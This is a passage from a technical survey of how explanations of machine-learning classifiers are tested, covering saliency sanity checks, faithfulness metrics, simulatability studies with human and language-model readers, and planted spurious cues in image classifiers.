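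*c-Eval* (2019) holds the explanation's features fixed, rather than deleting any, and finds the smallest change to the other features that flips the label. That change should be large if the explanation has captured what matters. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 3 × income + 4 × savings, in suitable units, is above a pass mark, and an applicant is 12 points above it. If both features can change, the smallest change that takes her to the pass mark is 12/√(3² + 4²) = 2.4. With savings fixed, her income has to fall by 12/3 = 4, and with income fixed, her savings have to fall by 12/4 = 3. Dividing these by 2.4 gives a score of 1.67 for the explanation "savings" and 1.25 for "income", compared with 1 for an empty explanation.

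This gives the score a natural zero point, but adding irrelevant features to an explanation can never lower the score, so explanations have to be the same size to be compared. On images, the method finds its changes with algorithms designed to fool classifiers, so the altered images may be unusual in their own way.

### Scrambling the model's weights

An explanation of a trained classifier should change if someone destroys what the classifier has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output. They illustrate it with the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. An edge detector draws the same outline of a dog whatever the weights are, and people may find the outline convincing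 because it looks like what a dog classifier should use.

Experimenters replace the model's weights with random ones, all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output layer back to the input. At each step they compare the new map with the original, for example by the rank correlation between their pixel scores. In a companion test, they compare the original map with one from a model trained on shuffled labels. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and the related method Guided Grad-CAM were independent of both the weights and the training data.

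An explanation method fails this test if its map looks the same for a trained network and a scrambled one. Such a map cannot even show that the network has learned anything. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights somehow. A method that highlighted random pixels, using the weights to seed the random number generator, would pass.

A method can pass this test even if its maps don't show what the model really uses. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), scrambling the last layer of an image network was enough to bring the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients maps before and after scrambling to about zero. Yet the method did no better than a random ranking under ROAR, and Bilodeau and colleagues found it close to guessing at predicting how a small change in a feature would affect the output. Some researchers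 still read more into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low correlation after scrambling and takes it to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees.

The same 2021 study also found that the test's outcome depends on how the experimenter draws the random weights. It suggests that scrambling the weights makes the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map could then change, and so pass the test, because of this added noise, which is a poor reason to pass it.

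*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that a failure can depend on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a randomised one may both produce maps of that object, since there is little else to highlight. The researchers made pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each model was trained to recognise, and its maps differed visibly from those of a randomised network. Plain gradients also passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either method. A failure on one dataset is a good reason to distrust a method's explanations on that dataset, but not to reject the method everywhere.

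### Keeping only claims that survive a test

All of these tests grade a finished explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, FAX, that tests an explanation while writing it. A language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision, using tools such as SHAP, and then lists the claims in its draft. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests that the claim could fail, each of which runs the other model on a changed input. For example, if the draft attributes a decision to a certain feature, the system edits that feature and checks whether the decision changes. The final text keeps the claims that survive, drops or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or hedges the rest.

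The main benchmark uses three programs trained to play an open-world game. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Each program chooses one of a fixed set of actions for the current state of the game, much as a classifier chooses a label. The language model Qwen3-32B, which FAX also uses to write its explanations, reads each explanation and predicts what the program will do in five edited states. Running the program shows which predictions are right.

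| Source of the explanation | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 |
| Same steps as FAX, without testing claims | 0.17 |
| Same steps, with general reflection on the draft | 0.18 |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

The comparison with general reflection is the most useful because it shows that rewriting alone does not help. Fluency scores did not indicate quality, since every version that used a language model scored at least 0.96. The experiment lacked one important control, a system that makes the same number of extra queries to the program without aiming them at particular claims. A score of 0.46 also means that more than half of the predictions were wrong. Because the predictions come from the explanation itself, the tests may be easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims.

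A benchmark can measure what an explanation adds only if the classifier does something the reader wouldn't have guessed. On three familiar tabular datasets, covering diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and about 0.5 for a random explanation. It could rely on general knowledge, such as that glucose matters for diabetes. When Kim and colleagues retrained each classifier without its most important feature, FAX held steady at 0.71 and the language model without access did worse.

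Kim and colleagues point out that a verified counterfactual does not prove a unique cause or a rule that holds in other cases. For example, a lender's model might approve an applicant because her income is high enough and her debt is low enough. Lowering her income below the cutoff would lose her the loan, and so would raising her debt above its cutoff. Running the model would confirm both claims, but neither factor is the only cause of the approval.

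Failed tests can mislead too. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with high debts or a rejected postcode, and an applicant has both. Lowering only her debts would not change the decision, so the test would count the claim that her debts contributed as refuted, even though the rule uses debt. Changing the two features separately and then together would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features.

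### Why the tests disagree

Researchers have proposed a great many automatic tests of explanations. *Unifying VXAI* collected them from 362 publications and merged those that work in similar ways into 41 groups. It then recorded which of seven qualities each group targets:

- *parsimony*: the explanation is concise
- *plausibility*: it fits human expectations
- *coverage*: the method can explain every case
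- *fidelity*: it reflects the model's true reasoning
- *continuity*: similar cases get similar explanations
- *consistency*: repeated runs give the same explanation
- *efficiency*: it is quick to compute

Fidelity gets the most attention, with 18 groups targeting it directly and 3 in part. Plausibility is next, with 12. Few of the tests come with a threshold for a good score, so the review recommends comparing explanations with random ones. The seven qualities do not include how much a reader learns. Plausibility may even work against learning, because an explanation that fits what the reader expected can add little.

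Tests of the same quality often disagree about the same explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight faithfulness criteria in a common form and found that they differ in three components:

- *The comparisons*: which changed inputs the experimenter sets against the original, such as the text without the selected words or with only those words.
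- *The assessment*: which response counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large drop in the score, no drop, or a drop of the size that the attributions predict.
- *The aggregation*: how the experimenter combines the results, usually as an average but sometimes as a correlation.

Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are three well-known criteria that can provably rank the same explanations differently. One example is a model with four features that gives an input a score of 20. Setting each feature to zero on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity is the average squared difference between these drops and the attributions. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest attributions.

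| Attributions to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. The first predicts every single-feature drop exactly, but its top two features are nearly useless by themselves, giving a score of only 1 when the other two are zero. The proof shows that such reversals are possible even for a simple model whose score never falls when a feature is added, but it doesn't show how often they happen in practice.

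Shanklin and colleagues argue that these disagreements are mostly not measurement errors. An explanation that highlights "wonderful" could mean that the prediction depends on the word or that the word alone is enough to produce it, and one claim can be true while the other is false. People should therefore decide what an explanation means before choosing a test for it. This is convincing for tests that only change the input, but even when the meaning is clear, the model's reaction to strange inputs can distort the score. The analysis also leaves out tests that change the model, such as ROAR.

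The choice has practical consequences in the United States, where a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with a form of Shapley value, which divides a joint effect among the factors that produce it. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

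## Experiments in which a reader predicts the classifier

In a simulatability experiment, a reader (a person or a language model) predicts the classifier's outputs on new inputs, once without the explanation and once with it. The experimenter attributes the difference in accuracy to the explanation. Tests on the classifier alone don't require anyone to read the explanation, so an explanation can pass all of them and still teach its reader nothing.

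Suppose readers study a lending classifier's past decisions and then predict 70% of its new decisions correctly. They study the past decisions again, this time with explanations, and then predict 79% correctly, a gain of 9 percentage points. Researchers can calculate this gain without knowing the classifier's true rule, because its own outputs serve as the correct answers. The 70% baseline also accounts for what the readers already knew, such as that lenders dislike debt.

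### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two versions of this test in 2017. In *forward simulation*, the reader gets an input and predicts the classifier's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader gets an input, the classifier's output and an explanation, then predicts how the classifier responds to a change in the input.

In the forward version of these experiments, the reader also gets an explanation of the test input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that this makes the task trivial for many methods. A LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, so a reader who sees a 93% chance of approval can answer "approve" without understanding the classifier. Three earlier studies used the same inputs for the explanations and the test, which risks this kind of label leakage.

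Hase and Bansal's own design has four safeguards:

- In the forward test, readers get explanations only for other inputs.
- Readers first study the same examples without explanations, which provides the baseline.
- The test includes as many inputs that the classifier gets wrong as inputs that it gets right.
- Readers must answer every question.

The third safeguard matters when readers can label the inputs themselves. If a classifier labels 90% of film reviews correctly, a reader can predict about 90% of its outputs just by giving the right label. On a balanced test, the same reader scores 50%. The fourth safeguard keeps methods such as anchors, whose rules may cover only a few inputs, from gaining an advantage. If readers could skip the inputs a rule doesn't cover, a very narrow rule would look better than it is.

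Withholding the explanation of the test input is harder when explanations are written reasons, because a reason for one answer may say nothing about the next question. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, therefore show the reader that explanation and correct for leakage afterwards. They count an explanation as leaking if the reader can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. Then they calculate the gain separately for the two groups and take the plain average:

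LAS = ½ · (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

Each gain is the reader's accuracy with the input and explanation minus their accuracy with the input alone. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and accuracy rises from 60% to 90% on those items but falls from 60% to 50% on the other 10. The overall gain is 26 points, but LAS is (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points.

The correction is only partial, because an explanation that restates the output still earns its full gain within the leaking group. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time in one dataset of everyday questions and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, because a good reason often points to its conclusion. But if 97% of explanations leak, half the LAS score depends on the remaining 3%. It therefore seems better to test readers on inputs other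 than the ones explained, wherever the explanation applies to more than one input.

### How much people have gained

Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 responses from 32 students. One classifier labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000. The students saw 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then saw the same examples with explanations added and repeated their predictions. The study tested five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, similar known cases ("prototypes"), a step-by-step path to a counterfactual, and a combination of all four.

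Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points (±9), and prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points (±9). None of the other 18 comparisons showed a clear effect.

This is weak support for any of the methods. Even if no explanation helped, about one of 20 comparisons would pass the usual significance test by chance. The prototype result also concerns a different classifier, because the prototype method is itself a model that explains its own decisions. But the uncertainty ranges are so wide that most of the methods could have had a useful effect that the study missed.

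The students also rated how well the explanations revealed the classifier's reasons. These ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped with counterfactual questions. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly help. Asking people whether they understand a classifier is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

A much larger experiment, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), also gave no simple ranking of methods. It tested feature attributions with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. How much a method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios, so a good result in one is weak evidence that the method will help in another.

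Researchers rarely test explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Of these, 16 were off topic and 128 had tested an explanation method with people, which is 0.7% of all the papers found.

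The true share is probably higher, because the search relied on particular wording. It would have missed Colin and colleagues' study, for instance, because the title and abstract contain neither "XAI" nor a phrase like "explainable AI". An earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences found tests with users in about one in five. Suh and colleagues say that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include such a test.

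The tests that do exist often reveal little about what people learned. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. In many, participants only said whether a method was explainable, or chose between it and an obviously worse alternative. These responses measure plausibility, but a reader can find an explanation convincing without being able to predict anything from it.

### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

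In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help readers predict the models' other answers. The questions require some background knowledge and have yes-or-no answers, so each model acts as a classifier with two labels. A reader sees a question and a model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and the related one "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"

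Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 test questions in each condition, the 2-point difference could well be chance. The increase in confidence is much larger, which is worrying if people are going to rely on such explanations.

The volunteers also described how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they gave a criterion that readers could apply to the new question and that GPT-4 applied too. They failed when the new question changed a condition that the explanation did not cover. Sometimes a persuasive detail led readers away from a correct first guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from it that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

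Hong and Roth also used two language models as readers, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared to gain about 30 points from explanations, and GPT-4.1 about 15. These gains are not comparable with the volunteers' 2 points, because the volunteers had to guess every time, while the models could reply that they couldn't guess. Hong and Roth counted those replies as wrong.

In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and predicted its answers to questions that GPT-4 had written:

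| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it was willing to answer | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on all questions, counting refusals as wrong | 47.6% | 80.7% |

The last row shows a gain of 33 points, but most of it comes from the model answering more often. With a coin toss in place of each missing answer, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points.

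The results also depended on the type of follow-up question. Volunteers gained 6 points on questions with added context and lost 2 on questions written by GPT-3.5. People and a language model gave the same prediction on only about 60% of the questions they both answered, which is not much better than chance when there are two possible answers. An explanation that helps a language model may therefore not help a person.

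### Normalized simulatability gain

A gain of 9 points means more when there is less room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. Their *normalized simulatability gain* is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the readers whose accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79, the score is (0.79 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. An earlier measure of counterfactual simulatability, published by Yanda Chen and others in 2024, used only the accuracy with explanations, so it also counted correct predictions that readers could have made without them.

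Mayne and colleagues applied the score to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions built from seven datasets and explained its answers. For instance, a model might predict from a patient's details whether the patient has heart disease. Six of the datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff leaving their jobs, incomes and bank marketing, and the seventh consists of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

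The reader sees the model's answer about one case and predicts its answer about a similar case. Both are real cases from the dataset and differ in at most two features, except in the moral dilemmas, which needed separate treatment. Mayne and colleagues chose real cases because invented cases in earlier work could be incoherent, such as patients with medically inconsistent details. They kept the cases similar because distant ones test other knowledge. For example, if a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, a reader still can't predict whether it thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each dataset.

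Five language models served as readers, and sometimes the reader was the same model that wrote the explanations. Averaged over the readers, explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. NSG also varied widely by dataset, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30%, meaning readers did better without its explanations.

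Some errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. Even a reader who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question could have reached an NSG of only 78%. The model's explanations achieved 36%, so this inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

The result also depends on how good the readers are. The two strongest readers gained about 5 points from explanations, and the other three gained 11 or 12. These gains correspond to an NSG of about 23% for the strongest readers and about 34% for the others. Without explanations, the weaker readers too often expected a small change in the case to alter the answer. When the answer stayed the same, one of them wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. Part of the gain therefore came from correcting a bias in the reader.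 A reader that always predicts the original answer would be a useful additional baseline.

Changing what the reader sees without an explanation can change how the models rank by gain. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test on only the Qwen 3 family, with readers who started without the model's original answer. The smallest model then had the highest gain instead of the lowest. It gave almost the same answer to everything, so a reader who saw one answer could predict most of the others. With this baseline, the gain includes the benefit of seeing that answer, which makes it a worse measure of the explanation.

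### Explanations by other models

Any sensible account of heart disease might help a reader predict how a language model diagnoses it. To measure how much of the improvement in prediction was specific to the model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. They did this for the top three models in each family and excluded readers related to the models involved.

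| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were better in every model family, by more than chance would account for. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The Gemma results support this, because those models had no hidden reasoning steps to draw on.

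However, the other models' explanations produced about 90% of the gain. That part of the gain is still informative, because different language models probably use many of the same criteria. An explanation by one can therefore be true of another, and a reader who learns those criteria learns something about both. But an NSG of 35% doesn't show that a model reported its own reasoning that well. The better evidence of self-knowledge is the difference of 2 to 4 points, which is small.

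Mayne and colleagues also counted the explanations after which all five readers were wrong, which made up between 5.8% and 15.1% of the total, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. A reader who trusted the principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

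Mayne and colleagues call such explanations "highly misleading", but their count can include cases that readers would also have got wrong without the explanation, so some of those cases may simply have been hard. The count still matters to anyone who relies on a single explanation, because a reader can make a serious error in a particular case even when the average gain is a third.

### When the reader can do the task itself

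Poché and others introduced ConSim in 2025 to test concept explanations on a large scale, using language models as readers. The reader gets a description of the task and, in most versions, 20 texts with the classifier's labels. It may also get a list of concepts that count for or against each label. It then predicts the classifier's labels on 20 new texts without any explanation of them. The classifier gets half of the 40 texts wrong.

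Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiment with different classifiers and readers on six datasets, including film reviews, news articles, short biographies labelled by occupation, and comments labelled by emotion. They also added feature attributions and written reasons. The concept methods ranked broadly as they had in the original experiment, but explanations made little difference to the scores.

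Three of the four readers averaged between 64% and 68% accuracy with or without an explanation. Concepts generally added 1 to 3 points. Attributions reliably helped only one reader, and written reasons helped none. The fourth reader, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with every kind of explanation.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the readers mostly ignored the classifier and labelled the texts themselves. Several results support this:

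- On film reviews from the site IMDB, readers that saw only the task and the label names gave the correct label over 90% of the time. They matched the classifier only about half the time, as one would expect when half its labels are wrong.
- Adding examples or explanations left most predictions unchanged. Any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time.
- Two concept methods gave very different descriptions of "dentist". One listed words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" in its favour, and the other listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" against it. Readers scored 71.2% with both methods on the set of occupations that included dentists.
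- Explanations helped most with comments whose emotions are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Readers had more to learn there because they could not easily label the comments themselves.

Telling the readers to imitate the classifier, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

Balancing the test inputs does not fully solve the problem, because a reader can predict some of a classifier's errors without having learned anything about it. A reader that always gives the correct label scores 50%, but readers that knew only the task and the label names scored above 70% on several datasets, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The readers and the classifier probably made the same mistakes for the same reasons, such as ambiguous text.

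### Hidden label names

One version of ConSim stops readers from labelling the texts on their own by replacing the label names with codes, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". The reader has to work out what each code means from the examples and explanations.

Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation called *classes-as-concepts*, in which each label has one concept, the label's own name. When the reader could already see the names, the explanation added only that the label "surgeon" goes with the concept "surgeon", and it changed accuracy by 0.2 points. When codes hid the names, the same explanation showed which name each code stood for. Accuracy was then 2.2 points higher than with the best real method and 13.8 points higher than with no explanation.

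The best real method therefore gained nearly 12 points in this version, and some of that gain probably came from decoding too. A concept described by "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" reveals that Class_6 means "dentist" almost as clearly as the word itself. Replacing words in the explanations with codes would not remove the problem, because synonyms and descriptions can still reveal the class name.

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

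- Test readers mainly on inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
- Include classes-as-concepts, or a similar explanation that only leaks labels, as a baseline.
- Use several language models as readers, prefer the more capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test on enough random samples, and report the size of the effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that readers can't solve from general knowledge.

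The last recommendation is probably the most important, because including more of the classifier's errors in the test helps only if the reader doesn't make the same errors. The study's readers were models with at most 15 billion parameters that did no step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at doing the task themselves.

### Why the two results differ

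One of these 2026 studies found that explanations reduced readers' errors by up to a third, while the other found that explanations made little difference. Both results can be right because the experiments were very different.

| | Mayne and colleagues | Poché and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader predicts | A language model's yes-or-no answers about people's records and moral dilemmas | The labels that a text classifier gives |
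| What the explanation describes | The model's answer in a very similar case | The classifier's labels in general, or on 20 other texts |
| What the reader sees without it | The answer in the similar case | Usually 20 texts with their labels |
| Gain in accuracy | 4 to 11 points | 1 to 3 points for concepts, with three of four readers |
| The same gain as NSG | 11% to 37% | Roughly 3% to 9% |

The last figure is converted from the typical scores because Poché and colleagues do not report NSG. With both on one scale, the gap is smaller but still large.

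Explanations could help the reader more easily in Mayne and colleagues' experiments than in ConSim. An explanation of one patient's diagnosis is most useful for predicting the diagnosis of a patient who differs in only one or two respects, and NSG fell as Mayne and colleagues increased the distance between cases. In ConSim, the reader has to apply what it learned to unrelated texts, and it has already seen 20 examples labelled by the classifier, which may contain much of the information the explanations would have added.

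The tasks also differ in how much a reader has to learn about the classifier. A reader can tell from general knowledge whether a film review is positive, but not how a particular language model weighs a patient's age against chest pain. Mayne and colleagues' datasets are therefore closer to the hard tasks that Poché and colleagues recommend.

The shortcut in ConSim is a strong objection to scoring by raw accuracy, but a weaker one to NSG, which subtracts what the reader could do without the explanation. The shortcut doesn't account for Mayne and colleagues' positive result. However, a gain near zero doesn't prove that an explanation is empty, because a reader that already has an answer may ignore the explanation. In the comparison with other models' explanations, most of what helped the readers was available to any capable model.

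Neither study tested people. Hong and Roth did, and their volunteers had an NSG of about 5%, though on different questions and with explanations from an older model. The best current evidence that explanations help readers predict a model therefore comes from experiments in which the readers were language models.

### Does predicting the outputs show knowledge of the reasoning?

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. However, an explanation can improve predictions and still be wrong about how the model works, and Hong and Roth say they do not treat their results as evidence of faithfulness.

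If a lender's classifier refuses applicants because of their postcodes, and those applicants are exactly the ones with high debts, an explanation that wrongly attributes the refusals to debt still lets a reader predict every decision. It could therefore get the highest possible NSG. A test can expose the error only if it includes someone whose postcode and debts point to different decisions.

Mayne and colleagues use only real records, which contain no such person. This limits their test, but it also excludes absurd patients and keeps the test relevant to the decisions the model will make.

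A reader who predicts poorly may still understand some or all of the classifier's rule. An applicant may learn that only income and debt count, yet mispredict many decisions because she doesn't know the pass marks. Another reader may know the whole rule but make mistakes in applying it.

An alternative is to test readers on the rules directly. *How informative is your XAI?* (2025) proposes a score called *information power*. Novices run a simulated nuclear power plant with advice and explanations from an AI system, and afterwards the experimenter tests which of the system's rules they have learned. For one reader,

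information power = a · Σⱼ γⱼ · (rules learned about feature j / all rules about feature j)

Here a is the classifier's accuracy, and the weights γⱼ add up to 1. Suppose a lender's classifier is 90% accurate and has one rule for each of four features, all weighted equally. A reader who learns three of the rules scores 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675.

This comes closer to measuring knowledge of the reasoning, and it would penalize a reader who wrongly blames debt. But it shouldn't include the factor a, since someone who learned the same three rules about a classifier that was 60% accurate would score only 0.45. A bigger problem is that the experimenter needs a complete list of the rules, which nobody has for a large neural network.

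Without such a list, prediction tests can still rule out particular mistakes if the experimenter chooses inputs on which rival explanations disagree. Suppose a lender's decisions are explained by applicants' debts, but an inspector suspects that the lender uses postcodes. She would have to invent applicants with low debts from rejected areas and applicants with high debts from accepted ones, then ask readers to predict the lender's decisions. If she is right, readers who believed the explanation about debt would get every prediction wrong.

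## Tests on models whose reasoning was planted

The inspector could design a test for postcodes only because she already suspected them. To find out whether an explanation would have made her suspect them, researchers can train a classifier to use postcodes, keep this secret, and give people explanations of its decisions. Because the researchers know which classifiers use postcodes, they can count how often people find the postcode rule and how often people report one in a classifier that doesn't have it.

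### Discoveries and false alarms

Suppose researchers train 100 lending classifiers, 50 that rely on postcode and 50 that ignore it. An auditor studies explanations of all 100 and reports a postcode rule in 40 of the first group and 15 of the second:

discovery rate = 40/50 = 80%

false-alarm rate = 15/50 = 30%

Neither rate means much alone, since an auditor who accused every lender would find every planted rule. If the explanations contained no information about postcodes, the two rates would be equal on average, no matter how the auditor interpreted the explanations.

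The false-alarm rate matters most when the cue is rare. If 50 of 1,000 real lenders use postcodes, this auditor would rightly accuse 40 of them and wrongly accuse 285 others, so only 12% of the accusations would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise that share to 46%.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) evaluates a method for finding unusual reliance on either the picture or the text in classifiers that use both. The method detected 81.0% of planted text shortcuts, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% on one dataset and 6.7% on another.

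### Spurious cues in image classifiers

A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, like a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in a set of photographs against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs. On backgrounds with no animal, the classifier labeled sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97% of the time.

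One test compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background, the cue the classifier used. It scored them on visual similarity, where 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done well when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained, scored below 0.08. But against a second ideal map, weighted by the attributions for the background alone, every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest at 0.98. Knowing which cue a classifier uses is therefore not enough to determine what a correct map looks like.

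Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median ratings for a normal model were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that this model's maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were wrong.

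In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They planted a cue, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had given other labels, and required more than 85% of them to switch to the cue's label. For a normal model, fewer than 10% could switch.

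These are the similarity scores for hand X-rays with the tag:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged X-ray, model that uses the tag, against an ideal map of the tag (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged X-ray, model that ignores the tag, against the same ideal map (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
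| Untagged X-ray, one model against the other (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows discoveries and the second shows false alarms. All four methods highlighted the tag even when the model did not use it, and the gap between the rows is at most 0.21. On the dog photographs, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the model that did not use it (0.76) than for the one that did (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relies on it. Blur was hard to detect with any of the methods, even when the researchers knew it was there.

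The third row concerns someone who has only ordinary X-rays, which have no tag for a map to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown cue, but their scores are less clear. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.37 is weak, so most of the methods did produce different-looking maps for the two models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. However, a hospital rarely has a clean copy of its classifier to compare, and a difference between two maps doesn't identify the cue.

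In a second user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers, and some, chosen at random, got a warning about possible spurious cues. One type of explanation came from TCAV, which measures how much a classifier's output depends on a concept the user names. Another type listed the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely recommend".

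| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model using a cue, no warning | Model using a cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV tended to reject the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV made people without a warning one point more doubtful about it, but a rating of 3 would probably not stop a company from releasing it.

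### Implanted triggers

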